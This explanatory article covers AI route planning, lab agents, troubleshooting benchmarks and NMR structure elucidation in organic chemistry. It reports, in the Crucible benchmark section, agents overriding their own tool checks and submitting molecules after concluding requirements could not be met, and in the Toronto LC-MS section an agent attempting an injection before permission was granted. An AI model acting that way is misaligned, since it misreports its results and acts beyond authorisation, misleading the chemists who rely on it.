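Testing such a model fairly on a famous molecule is hard, because the published synthesis may be in its training data. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a test that largely avoids this problem (Kamber 2026, *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*). A total synthesis builds a complex molecule, usually a natural product, from simple purchasable chemicals. Noah Burns of Stanford, Timothy Newhouse of Yale and Sarah Reisman of Caltech supplied four targets from unpublished syntheses that their groups had finished or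 were still working on. They could therefore compare each proposal with chemistry their groups had tried.

| Target | Professor | The group's own synthesis | Steps in the three AI routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDGT-4, a membrane lipid with a 68-membered ring and 22 stereocentres | Burns | Completed | 29 to 35 |
| Triconnarin D, a natural product with six stereocentres | Newhouse | Completed | 27 to 31 |
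| A two-ring intermediate with five adjacent stereocentres | Newhouse | In progress | 10 to 15 |
| An oxygen-rich compound with four rings and ten stereocentres | Reisman | Nearly completed | 26 to 29 |

A stereocentre is an atom whose neighbours can be arranged in two mirror-image ways. A molecule with ten stereocentres can have up to 1,024 versions with the same atoms and bonds, and the synthesis has to produce the right one. Three of the stereocentres in triconnarin D are also crowded and hard to build, because each is a carbon atom bonded to four other carbons.

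Early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and the finished Claude Mythos 5.1, each planned a route to every target. Each received an image of the structure and the same prompt. They had no access to the internet, the literature or reaction databases, and could use only code running on the local machine, such as the chemistry toolkit RDKit. Each had one attempt per target, which took between 26 and 84 minutes. Nobody edited or selected the results, and the professors did not know which model had written which route.

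All twelve attempts produced a complete route. Burns called them "the kinds of initial retros [retrosyntheses] I expect from early-year grad students", and Newhouse also put them at about the level of a first-year graduate student. A supervisor would expect a first plan from a student at that level to be sensible but to need changes. Reisman thought the model could help with the kind of synthesis her group does.

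In the tests by Burns and Reisman, parts of several routes matched chemistry that their groups had used or investigated. This is the most encouraging result, since the models could not have looked it up. It does not show that the routes would work, because a group investigates many ideas that it later abandons.

One of the twelve routes was for the wrong structure, so it would produce the wrong compound even if every reaction succeeded. Software can easily catch this error by comparing the target with the route's final product when the target is supplied as text, but in this test it was supplied as a picture.

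The models also listed the steps they rated most likely to fail. In the Burns and Reisman tests, these lists included some of the steps that the professor doubted. With a reliable list, a chemist could try the riskiest reactions on a cheap substitute molecule before spending months on the rest. But some overlap is likely by chance. If a model picked five steps at random from a 30-step route and a professor doubted five, the two lists would share at least one step about 63% of the time. The professors' doubts are also predictions, which can be confirmed only by running the reactions.

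In the Newhouse and Reisman tests, the models mostly chose reactions with plenty of precedent. Kamber, a chemist at Anthropic, accepts that the tests therefore don't show whether the models can find a less obvious cut that shortens a synthesis, which is much of what distinguishes an expert's plan. Familiar reactions could be an advantage for a robot, though, because they are more likely to work without adjustment.

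Kamber also counts the length of the GDGT-4 routes as a limitation. If 29 steps ran in a single line at 90% yield each, less than 5% of the material would remain. Chemists reduce these losses by making large pieces separately and joining them late. With two branches of 14 steps each and one step to join them, material passes through only 15 steps and about 21% remains, though all 29 reactions still have to work.

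The blinding was also limited, because the professors knew that all the routes came from AI models. They had no routes by students or planning software to compare these with, so their comparison with graduate students is a general impression. Anthropic ran the test on its own models and used only four targets, all very difficult, so the results provide little evidence about the short routes to drug-like molecules that most medicinal chemists need.

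### Route planning at AstraZeneca

Capable planning tools have existed for years, but the average chemist in a university or small laboratory still doesn't use them (Kamber, *Making Claude a chemist*, June 2026). Large drug companies have gone further. At AstraZeneca, chemists can ask a system called ChatInvent in ordinary language to design molecules and plan how to make them. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to turn a prototype into a system more scientists could use.

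The prototype was a single agent that held the instructions for every tool. As the developers added tools, the instructions grew longer and the agent became less reliable. They replaced it with a supervisor agent that splits up a request and passes the parts to specialised agents. The synthesis agent has two main tools. AiZynthFinder, AstraZeneca's own open-source planner, searches for routes, and Precedent Finder looks up known reactions similar to a proposed one.

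Most of the problems that He and colleagues list have little to do with chemical insight. Agents shortened file names, left out required settings, or said the results were in a file but didn't supply it. Some of these errors disappeared when the team moved to a newer language model. The developers addressed others by writing stricter instructions, sometimes with the important rules in capital letters.

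In an error more dangerous for chemistry, the supervisor sometimes cut off the end of a long SMILES string when passing it to another agent. If acetic acid, CC(=O)O, loses its last character, it becomes CC(=O), which is valid SMILES for acetaldehyde. The planner would then return a sensible route to the wrong compound with no error message. The developers now let some agents see the user's original request, so those agents don't depend on the supervisor's copy. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a text error like this can carry through to a physical experiment.

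AstraZeneca's agents also tried to solve chemistry problems themselves when they should have called a tool, so the developers forbade it. Anthropic's test did nearly the opposite and relied on the models' own knowledge of reactions. AstraZeneca developed its rule while working with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models, so the rule may now be stricter than necessary. It still lets a chemist trace a suggestion to a particular program and look up the precedents behind it.

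He and colleagues also built automated tests, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what the agents do. A typical test asks how to make a particular molecule and checks that the agents use AiZynthFinder correctly. The agents pass if the request reaches the planner and the answer comes back, so a chemist still has to judge whether the route is any good.

### From a route to a procedure

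Even a flawless route only lists which compound turns into which. The first reaction in the worked example joins an ester and a boronic acid to give the two-ring ester. A planner may add that this is a Suzuki coupling, but a chemist can't run the reaction from that information alone.

The first missing details are the reaction conditions, which include the palladium catalyst, base, solvent, temperature, reaction time and whether to keep out air. Software trained on earlier reactions can suggest some of these. But conditions that suit most Suzuki couplings may be wrong for this one. For instance, a strong base in hot water could break down the ester during the coupling.

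Quantities depend on the scale and on which ingredient the chemist can use in excess. To make up to one millimole (242 milligrams) of the two-ring ester, a chemist would need 215 milligrams of the bromo ester and, for a 20% excess, 182 milligrams of the boronic acid. The amount of solvent also matters because it affects how fast the reaction runs and whether everything dissolves.

The order of addition can determine whether a reaction works. In many amide couplings, the chemist first activates the acid with a reagent and then adds the amine, but the drawing of the reaction doesn't show this order. If the amine is added too early, some activating reagents react with it, leaving less amine to react with the acid.

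Purification can change which route is best. The three-step route in the example includes a reaction that seems unnecessary, converting the ester to the acid, but it makes the product easier to purify. The acid dissolves in alkaline water as a salt, while leftover ester and many other impurities stay in an organic solvent. Acidifying the water then precipitates the product as a solid. A planner that penalizes every step counts the extra reaction against the route but gives no credit for the easier purification.

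Planners struggle to learn such details because reaction databases usually record the main ingredients and often the yield, but rarely the order of addition or how someone purified the product. Kamber adds that the data contain few failures, so a model is trained on thousands of couplings that worked and hardly any similar ones that didn't. Published procedures give more detail but are also incomplete, and a new intermediate has no published procedure. The usual solution is to adapt one for a similar compound, which is why a tool like Precedent Finder is useful alongside a planner.

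Adapting a procedure is partly guesswork, and a chemist typically tries it on a small scale and changes it if it fails. Chemists still did this work for the platform Coley and others built in 2019. A 30-step plan like Claude's would need 30 such procedures, many for compounds nobody had handled before.

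## How is a failed synthesis debugged, and how much of this can an agent do?

A procedure developed for one compound often fails the first time a chemist tries it on a similar one. A symptom such as a flask with no product can have several causes. To debug the synthesis, the chemist lists them, judges how likely each one is, runs a test whose result depends on which cause is correct, and revises the list.

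### Five kinds of fault

Separating faults by where they arise helps with debugging, because a fault in the chemistry, such as a poor catalyst, needs a very different remedy from a fault in the equipment, such as a blocked pipette tip.

| Fault | Example in a coupling reaction | Observation that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A blocked tip adds no catalyst | Failures follow a tip, a position on the plate or a time of day, whatever the chemistry |
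| Materials | The boronic acid has decomposed in its bottle | A reaction that used to work now fails, and works again with a fresh bottle |
| Reaction conditions | The temperature is too low, or the base doesn't dissolve | A little product forms, and the amount changes with temperature, time or solvent |
| Workup | The product stays on the filter or in the water layer | The crude mixture contains product, but the purified sample has hardly any |
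| Route | A bulky group blocks the reacting position | The same chemicals couple a simpler molecule, but this one fails under all conditions |

Chemists usually begin by checking what happened to the starting material. If all of it remains in the flask, the reaction did not happen, and there was no product to lose in the workup. If the starting material is gone but the chemist finds no product, either it turned into something else, or the product formed and the chemist lost it or failed to recognise it.

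The school students, for example, lost their Suzuki product on the filter. The standard way to catch this is to analyse the crude mixture before the workup, but a sample of the clear liquid would also have missed an insoluble product, so they would have had to test the solid.

A product can also be present and go unrecognised. Some compounds pick up charge poorly, so they give a weak signal in a mass spectrometer. Two compounds that leave the chromatography column together can look like one. As a result, a chemist may spend days trying to fix a successful reaction or may accept a failed one.

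Repeating a failed experiment, as many people do, exposes only random faults. Delley and colleagues point out that repetition could not have fixed either pipetting error in their dyed-water tests, since both recurred in the same way every time. To investigate the dye left inside the tips, their agent also ran a control with all eight tips dry. The readings varied by only 1.4%, which ruled out an error in the shape of the trough or the height of the liquid.

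### A Suzuki coupling that returns only bromide

The reasoning can be written as a calculation. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

A chemist tries to couple a bromide with a boronic acid and recovers only the bromide. From experience, the chemist assigns probabilities to four possible causes: an inactive catalyst (0.4), a decomposed boronic acid (0.3), a problem with the base (0.2) and an unreactive bromide (0.1).

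The chemist then runs a control, using the same bottles and conditions but a different bromide that reliably reacts. If the catalyst, boronic acid or base is at fault, the control should fail too, although a partly deactivated catalyst can sometimes still convert an easy bromide. If the original bromide is the problem, the control should almost always work.

In this case it works. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each cause by the chance of that result under that cause, then divides each product by their sum, 0.150.

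| Cause | Before the control | Chance that the control works | Product of the two | After the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead catalyst | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 13% |
| Decomposed boronic acid | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 10% |
| Base problem | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 13% |
| Unreactive bromide | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 63% |

An unreactive bromide, initially the least likely cause, is now the most likely, at 63%. There is still more than a one in three chance that the cause is something else, so it would be hasty to give up on the bromide. If the control had failed, the probability of an unreactive bromide would have dropped below 1%, and the catalyst would have been the most likely cause, at 45%.

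The calculation assumes that there is exactly one cause and that it is on the list. Real failures can have two causes at once. A cause the chemist never thought of, such as a hotplate that switched off overnight, starts with a probability of zero, and no result can raise it. A careful chemist therefore reserves some probability for "something else". The chances in the third column are also judgements based on experience of failed reactions, which chemists seldom publish.

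### Choosing the next test

A good test is one that is expected to remove a lot of uncertainty for its cost. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each cause and the answer is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The four suspects start with 1.85 bits. To value a test, the chemist works out the entropy after each possible result, averages these according to how likely the results are, and subtracts the average from 1.85.

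The control is a mediocre first test. It has an 85% chance of failing, and a failure only rules out the bromide, which was already an unlikely cause. The table compares the control with two alternatives. The comparison assumes that an NMR spectrum of the boronic acid gives the correct result 95% of the time, and that fresh catalyst makes the reaction work 90% of the time if the old catalyst was inactive and 5% of the time otherwise.

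| Test | Hours | Expected information (bits) | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with a reliable bromide | 16 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Repeat with fresh catalyst | 16 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| NMR spectrum of the boronic acid | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.2 |

Taking an NMR spectrum of the boronic acid ranks first by a wide margin, even though the boronic acid isn't the most likely cause. If the spectrum is clean, the probability that the boronic acid is at fault falls from 30% to 2%, and the probability that the catalyst is dead rises to 56%. Trying fresh catalyst is then the obvious next test, and it might also fix the reaction.

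Time isn't always the right divisor, because several overnight reactions can run side by side, and dozens can run on a plate. If the bromide took six steps to make, the milligrams an experiment uses matter more than the hours it takes. The control then looks much better, because it uses a cheap purchased bromide instead of the one made in six steps.

### When to change the route

If a step keeps failing, a chemist should at some point stop repairing it and switch to a route that avoids it. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than the time it takes divided by the time the other route would take. For example, if an attempt takes one day and the other route would certainly work but take ten days, the attempt needs a chance of more than 10%.

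That chance falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the step can work at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of succeeding. The chance drops to 12% after one failure and just under 10% after two, so the chemist should switch at that point. If the alternative took 20 days, it would make sense to persist until the fifth failure.

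A change of route can be as small as replacing the bromide with the more reactive iodide, or swapping the partners so that the awkward ring carries the boron. Planning software can suggest such changes in minutes, but it may propose the same step again unless someone specifies which reaction failed.

### An agent in charge of an LC-MS instrument

In November 2026 a team at the University of Toronto let an agent decide what to measure on a plate of real reactions, some of which had gone wrong. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen of oxidants for joining two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye. The plate held six oxidant systems in four amounts each, plus four control wells. The agent proposed the screen, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared all 28 wells by hand. The agent then chose the order of the LC-MS measurements, interpreted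 the results and decided what to repeat.

The agent could not command the instrument directly. A researcher first approved the objective, the method, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections, and software checked every request against those limits. The checks refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls in the main campaign, including one attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act and three repeats of an identical call. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, in which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. People could still change the limits without going through the approval step. When the researcher wanted every well measured, the interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new limit was entered directly into the database.

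The agent flagged two wells as probable failed transfers and a third as a poor draw of liquid, and organic chemists agreed. It relied on an internal standard, a reference compound that people had added to every well in the same amount after the reaction. If the standard is missing from a measurement, the sample never properly reached the instrument, so the measurement can't be used to judge the reaction. Without this check, the agent could mistake a handling fault for an ineffective oxidant.

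This diagnosis is correct but easy. In later tests with the same data, the prompt included a numerical cut-off for the standard and instructions to retry once and then exclude the well, which a short script could follow. The agent re-injected one of the two wells, but neither ever gave usable data. Nobody established how the samples were lost, though the hand filtration into a new plate is an obvious possible cause.

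The agent's interpretation of the chemistry was more impressive. In the wells with hypochlorite, nearly all the starting material had disappeared, yet the best of them gave only about 8% as much product as the best well on the plate. Choosing a condition by how much starting material disappeared would therefore have been a mistake. In the weakest wells, the isotope pattern didn't fit the product because a carbon-rich impurity left the column at the same time, so the agent reported those amounts as upper limits. The agent ranked potassium permanganate first overall, and it also came first when the team integrated the peaks with the manufacturer's software. Each condition was tested in only one well, so no replicate reactions support the ranking.

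Since every well was eventually measured, the team could not tell from the campaign whether the agent made good choices. They tested this by replaying the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the agent. The simulator revealed a well's result only when the agent selected that well. The agent never found the best condition with one or two injections, found it in two campaigns out of three with four, and always found it with eight or more. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

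Random order is a weak baseline, as the paper accepts. Each row of the plate holds one oxidant, so a chemist could pick one of the four amounts at random, measure all six oxidants at that amount, and then measure the other three amounts of whichever oxidant did best. By the team's figures, this fixed rule would find the best well in about seven injections on average, the same as the agent. When the agent had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one 21st. The replay shows that an agent can search sensibly when measurements are scarce, but it gives no reason to prefer an agent to a simple schedule.

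### Catching mistakes before the run

Some failures begin in the instructions, and those are the easiest to fix. *AutoLabs* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a file for a pipetting robot called Big Kahuna. A supervisor agent divides the work among specialist agents that clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange vials and set heating and stirring. Another agent then checks the protocol.

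The team compared two kinds of check. In a guided check, the agent goes one by one through a list of common errors, such as using the wrong size of vial rack. In an unguided check, it rereads the whole conversation and protocol, corrects any errors it finds, and repeats this up to five times. The team tested 20 configurations of the system, with ten runs of each, on five experiments ranging from a set of calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates. It scored the protocols against ones it had written by hand.

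Guided checks did more to correct the steps, while unguided checks did more to correct the amounts of chemicals, cutting the error by 37% in the weakest configuration and by over half in the others. Part of that reduction probably came from using a stronger model, because the unguided checks always ran on o3-mini, a reasoning model, even when the agents that wrote the protocol used the weaker GPT-4o. Switching those agents to o3-mini also cut the errors sharply.

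In one case, the weaker model treated an additive supplied as a 1% solution as though it were pure. In another experiment, an agent queried a calculation tool for "ammonia" when the bottle held 28% ammonia, and got the wrong concentration. In the laboratory, either error would look like a problem with the chemistry, so a chemist could spend a week trying new catalysts and temperatures without checking the calculations.

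*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot had fully run two of the five experiments by July 2026. Working with an expert engineer improved the protocols significantly, but the expert still missed some errors, including a forgotten stirring command and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate protocols than if they had left the decisions to the system.

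GPT-4o and o3-mini are far behind current models, so these error rates are out of date. The more lasting limitation is that the system's self-correction ends when the file goes to the robot, so it can repair a faulty protocol but can't detect when a sound one yields no product.

### Benchmarks of troubleshooting

The broadest chemistry benchmark of 2026 covers several skills that debugging needs. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 1,078 tasks and gave them 75 chemistry tools. The tasks include planning routes, predicting yields, writing protocols for a simulated robot, improving reaction conditions and working out structures. Programs graded the answers, and all the laboratory work used simulations or stored measurements. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1. The benchmark did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so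 the best agents available would probably score higher.

The results on failed reactions are the most relevant. The models made 140 predictions for reactions with measured yields below 20%, and only one was within ten percentage points of the measured yield. One mixture contained an isoxazole, a small ring that can bind to palladium. GLM-5.3 raised the possibility that it might poison the catalyst, but dismissed this as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. On average, every model predicted higher yields than the chemists had measured. In the terms of the Suzuki example, the models' starting probabilities of success are too high, which will make them slow to identify the right cause when a reaction fails.

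In the optimisation tasks, an agent chose conditions to test and received the published yield for each. A score of 0 meant it did no better than random choice with the same number of experiments, and 1 meant it found the best conditions available. The top score was 0.464, from a model ranked twelfth of 14 overall. In most of the Suzuki tasks, triphenylphosphine, an old and cheap ligand, had the highest average yield. The three models with the best overall scores began with newer, more fashionable ligands and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, so their chemical knowledge may have lowered their scores on these tasks.

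Agents also overrode their own checks. In one task, an agent ranked a structure first even after a tool showed that its formula was wrong, placing it above a candidate with the correct formula. In seven design tasks, no molecule could meet the requirements, and the correct answer was to say so. The models still submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement could not be met. An agent with this habit might keep adjusting a reaction that can't work instead of looking for another route.

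Other benchmarks cover narrower parts of the job:

- **Procedures.** Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ChemReason-Bench*, built 7,306 tasks from 500 reactions. Models put steps in order, judge whether a step or condition is valid, and fill in missing ones. The results varied clearly between models, and extra training improved small models without closing the gap to the strongest.
- **Conditions.** *RxnOptBench* (2026) concerns the optimisation of reaction conditions in organic chemistry.
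- **Choosing tests.** In *ChemDeduce* (2026), a model identifies an unknown chemical by requesting simulated experiments. Two annotators with chemistry backgrounds sort the wrong answers by cause. A model may misread a result, settle on an answer before the evidence has excluded the alternatives, pick a close relative that gives the same results, or wander off to a candidate with little support.
- **Robot errors.** *LabRobFail* generates failures in simulation by disturbing the robot's controls, the physics or the meaning of the task. A model has to detect each failure, say when it happened, classify it, rate its severity and suggest a correction.

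The error categories in *ChemDeduce* apply well to debugging. A chemist who discards the bromide at 63% has settled on an explanation too early, and one who blames the catalyst when the base is at fault has picked a cause closely related to the real one.

The most direct test of troubleshooting comes from biology. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal introduces a benchmark from the software company Benchling that uses thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve laboratory protocols. Organic chemists need an equivalent built from real failed reactions with confirmed causes. Testing general knowledge is a poor substitute. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which skill at answering questions did not reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory.

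### What the data can and can't reveal

Agents do best when an instrument has already recorded something abnormal, such as a missing internal standard or an unexpected mass from a by-product, and they know what a normal result looks like. In the third dyed-water test by Delley and colleagues, the agent noticed that its measurements disagreed with its predictions. From the pattern, it worked out that concentrated dye was saturating the camera, that nearly empty wells were letting air into the tips, and that light from the walls of the wells was distorting readings at the edge of the plate. It adjusted its next experiments accordingly.

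Other faults produce the same data as each other, so telling them apart takes a new physical test. A dead catalyst, a decomposed boronic acid and a bad base can all give a spectrum of unchanged bromide. To find out which is to blame, somebody has to run a control reaction or try a fresh bottle of reagent. There is much less evidence that agents can do this. One agent designed and ran such a test to find the fault in its pipetting, but the liquids were dye and water. The LC-MS agent could only inject the same samples again, since it had no way to prepare a new reaction.

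The hardest faults to diagnose leave no trace in the data. A stirrer may stop overnight and start again before anyone arrives. Someone may leave a bottle open in damp air, pick up the wrong bottle, or throw away a filter with the product on it. Unless a sensor, camera or notebook recorded the event, an agent can only guess. Side-view video revealed the cause of the failed dilution series, but an ordinary flask in a fume hood has no camera beside it.

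### Debugging a route of several steps

There is very little evidence on whether agents can debug a multi-step synthesis. No agent in the experiments and benchmarks above carried the product of one reaction into the next, noticed a later failure and traced it back to its source. The experiments involved one-step reactions or coloured water, and the benchmarks treat each task separately.

Good results on single reactions may not carry over to multistep routes, where a problem can appear days after its cause. A trace of a sulfur compound left over from the second step may do no harm until the fifth, where it poisons the palladium in a Suzuki coupling. The coupling then fails even though the catalyst, boronic acid and base are good, and the control with a purchased bromide works. By the earlier calculation, the bromide made in the route looks unreactive, and the chemist may abandon a sound route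 because of an impurity that another purification would have removed.

Each diagnostic reaction also uses up a larger share of the remaining material as the route goes on. If every step had the 72% yield that the school students averaged for their amide, about a fifth of the material would be left after five steps. Chemists keep a small sample of each intermediate so that they can go back and find where an impurity first appeared. An agent could do the same, but only if a person or machine had set the samples aside before anyone knew they would be needed.

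## How do chemists establish what a compound is, and why is a matching spectrum not proof?

Chemists establish a structure by combining measurements, because each one rules out possibilities that the others leave open. The difficulty depends on whether they already have a structure in mind. In structure verification, a chemist checks whether the data fit an expected structure, such as the product of a planned amide coupling. In structure elucidation, the chemist has to find the structure from the data, for example that of an unknown compound from a sea sponge. *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* (Hu, Tubb and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 10²⁰ to 10⁶⁰ possible structures for molecules with up to 36 non-hydrogen atoms, a size range that includes most drug-like molecules.

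Verification is easier because the starting materials and the reaction limit what could have formed. But a chemist who tests only the expected structure may miss another that fits equally well.

### From a mass to a structure

The amide from the route-planning example, C₂₁H₁₉NO₂, shows how the evidence builds up. Its methoxy and amide groups are at opposite ends of two linked benzene rings, and the amide's nitrogen carries a benzyl group (a third benzene ring attached through a CH₂).

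HRMS narrows down the possible formulas but can leave more than one. The usual tolerance of 5 parts per million allows a larger error for heavier molecules. For an ion with a mass-to-charge ratio (*m/z*) of 505, it is about 0.0025 units either way. Three carbon atoms weigh 0.0034 units less than a sulfur atom with four hydrogens, so if two possible formulas differ only by that swap, a measurement halfway between them fits both. A chemist could usually tell them apart by looking for a small extra peak two units higher, because about 4% of sulfur atoms are two units heavier than most.

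Even a formula known with certainty doesn't show which isomer a compound is. In the amide, the methoxy group can occupy three positions relative to the bond between the linked rings, and so can the amide group, which gives nine isomers. Reversing the amide group, so that the nitrogen is attached to the linked rings and the CH₂ to the carbonyl carbon (the one double-bonded to oxygen), gives nine more.

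Ordinary one-dimensional NMR identifies fragments. The hydrogen spectrum of the intended amide has a peak for the three methoxy hydrogens, another for the two CH₂ hydrogens, and a crowded region for the 13 ring hydrogens. The carbon spectrum reveals symmetry. In the intended compound, the methoxy and amide groups both point directly away from the bond between the rings, so several pairs of carbons are equivalent and the 21 carbons give only 15 peaks. There are 17 peaks if one group is elsewhere on its ring, and 19 if both are. As long as no peaks overlap by accident, a count of 15 therefore distinguishes the intended compound from the rest of the first nine isomers, while a count of 17 would leave four candidates.

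Counting peaks can't distinguish the intended amide from a reversed one, which also gives 15. The position of the CH₂ peak would make an experienced chemist suspicious, and two-dimensional NMR can tell the two apart. It plots pairs of nuclei that influence each other, which shows how the atoms are connected. One type, COSY, shows which hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms. The intended amide gives a COSY signal between the CH₂ and the NH because they are next to each other. The signal is missing from the reversed amide because the carbonyl carbon separates them.

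Another experiment, HMBC, links hydrogens to carbons that are usually two or three bonds away. It can connect fragments that have no neighbouring hydrogens, but it doesn't show whether a connection spans two bonds or three. In both versions of the amide, the CH₂ hydrogens would give an HMBC signal with the carbonyl carbon. This ambiguity wouldn't matter in the planned coupling, because benzylamine can't give the reversed amide, but a chemist identifying the contents of an unlabelled bottle would have to rule out that structure.

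X-ray crystallography can resolve most of the remaining uncertainty about a compound's structure. X-rays scatter off the electrons in a single crystal, and software uses the scattered pattern to calculate where the atoms are. The chemist first has to grow a good crystal, which many compounds never form, and one crystal may not represent the rest of the sample. Hydrogen atoms are hard to locate, and elements with similar numbers of electrons are easy to confuse.

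For a known compound, a chemist can skip much of this by comparing the sample with an authentic reference, but a new compound has no reference. The comparison is reliable only if the reference is correctly identified and has not degraded. Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, had to drop one of the 16 molecules in a set of test spectra because the sample had degraded and the spectra no longer matched its label.

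### Mirror images

Some molecules exist in two forms, called enantiomers, that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Each atom in one form has the same neighbours at the same distances as its counterpart in the other, so their NMR spectra in an ordinary solvent are identical. Such a spectrum therefore can't establish which of the two forms a molecule is, known as its absolute configuration. The two forms can have very different effects in the body. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

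NMR can often establish a molecule's relative configuration, or how its stereocentres are arranged with respect to one another. Diastereomers, which are versions of a molecule that differ at some stereocentres but aren't mirror images, have different distances between their atoms, so their spectra differ. A molecule with ten stereocentres can have up to 512 mirror-image pairs, and ordinary NMR can at best narrow these down to one pair.

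To go further, a chemist has to introduce something with a known handedness. Espejo Morales and colleagues mention solvents that exist in one mirror-image form. These interact differently with the two forms of the compound, so the two forms can have different spectra. The chemist still needs a reference or a reliable rule to decide which spectrum belongs to which form. The chemist can also attach a reagent of known handedness, or start from a material of known configuration and avoid reactions that could change it. Crystallography can also determine absolute configuration, most easily if the molecule contains a heavier atom such as bromine.

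### Choosing among candidates with DP4

Software can easily check whether a structure is consistent with the data. Espejo Morales and colleagues gave an AI agent tools that check the formula, the number of rings and multiple bonds, the number of hydrogens, and the number of distinct hydrogen and carbon environments. They emphasise that a candidate can pass without being the true structure. For instance, all four isomers of the amide with 17 carbon peaks would pass every check.

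To choose among such candidates, chemists can calculate the NMR spectrum each should give and compare it with the measured one. A program first finds the shapes the molecule is likely to adopt as its bonds rotate. It then uses quantum mechanics to calculate a chemical shift, or peak position, for each atom in each shape, and averages the results across the shapes. The remaining errors are about as large as the differences chemists want to detect. *Doubling the Power of DP4 for Computational Structure Elucidation* (Ermanis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) compared 12 calculation methods and found average errors for carbon of about 1.6 to 2.5 parts per million (ppm), the unit of chemical shift. Diastereomers typically differ by about 1 to 2 ppm.

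DP4, which Steven Smith and Jonathan Goodman of the University of Cambridge introduced in 2010, combines the errors into a probability for each candidate:

*P*ᵢ = ∏ₖ [1 − *T*(|*e*ᵢₖ| / *σ*)] ÷ Σⱼ ∏ₖ [1 − *T*(|*e*ⱼₖ| / *σ*)]

- *P*ᵢ is the probability that candidate *i* is the correct structure.
- *e*ᵢₖ is the error for atom *k*, which is the shift calculated for candidate *i* minus the measured shift. The program first applies a linear correction to the calculated shifts to remove errors that affect the whole spectrum.
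- *σ* is the typical spread of such errors in molecules of known structure. Carbon and hydrogen have different values.
- *T* is the cumulative Student's *t*-distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal one. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, *ν*, sets how thick they are. The expression 1 − *T* is the chance of an error at least this large in one direction, so it shrinks as the fit gets worse.
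- ∏ₖ multiplies these chances for all the atoms compared.
- Σⱼ adds up the products for all the candidates on the list, including candidate *i*.

The Goodman Group (2010) recommends the *t*-distribution because a normal curve is more likely to overstate the probability. Large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts, even for correct structures. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the errors as independent, although a calculation that is poor for one atom is often poor for its neighbour too.

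According to *Computational NMR of Carbohydrates*, Smith and Goodman tested the method on 117 molecules with up to 64 possible diastereomers, and it made correct assignments with high confidence much more often than earlier measures did. Ermanis and colleagues later tested improved versions on 42 difficult molecules. By their own measures, these versions halved the uncertainty about the structure and reduced overconfidence sevenfold.

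A serious weakness of the denominator is that it makes the probabilities of the listed candidates add up to 100% even when the true structure isn't among them. Suppose a chemist compares three carbon shifts, with *σ* at 2.3 ppm and *ν* at 11. Candidates A and B are wrong, and C is the true structure.

| Candidate | Error at each carbon | Product of the three chances | Probability if only A and B are listed | Probability if all three are listed |
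|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 ppm | 0.000044 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 6.9 ppm | 0.0000002 | 0.5% | Less than 0.001% |
| C | 1.15 ppm | 0.031 | Not listed | 99.9% |

A is a poor fit, with errors two or three times the usual size, but it gets a probability of 99.5% because B fits even worse. With more carbons, that probability would quickly approach 100%. A chemist who looked at the errors would notice the poor fit, but an automated system that read only the probability would accept A.

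Mistakes in the data can have the same effect. *The DP5 probability, quantification and visualisation of structural uncertainty in single molecules* (Howarth and Goodman, 2022) describes a case in which chemists had missed a peak in the spectrum. DP4 gave the wrong structure a probability of 100%, even though the right one was also among the candidates.

DP5, the method they propose, scores each structure on its own, so all the candidates can score badly. For every carbon atom, it compares the error with 63,542 known errors from 5,140 molecules, giving more weight to atoms in similar surroundings. It combines the results into a score for the molecule, then adjusts it using examples of correct and deliberately mismatched spectra. With the peak missing, DP5 gave both structures low probabilities. When the researchers added the peak, the correct structure's probability rose to 21.6% and the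 wrong one's stayed at zero.

DP5 can give a probability of at most about 72%, because some wrong structures would match an ordinary carbon spectrum just as well as the right one. Other evidence, such as the known sequence of reactions, can raise a chemist's confidence further. DP5 is also less sensitive than DP4 to small differences. In a test on 42 molecules using carbon data alone, DP5 picked the right diastereomer for 16 and DP4 for 19. Howarth and Goodman recommend using DP5 to check whether any candidate is plausible and DP4 to choose among those that are.

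### Wrong compounds that pass the check

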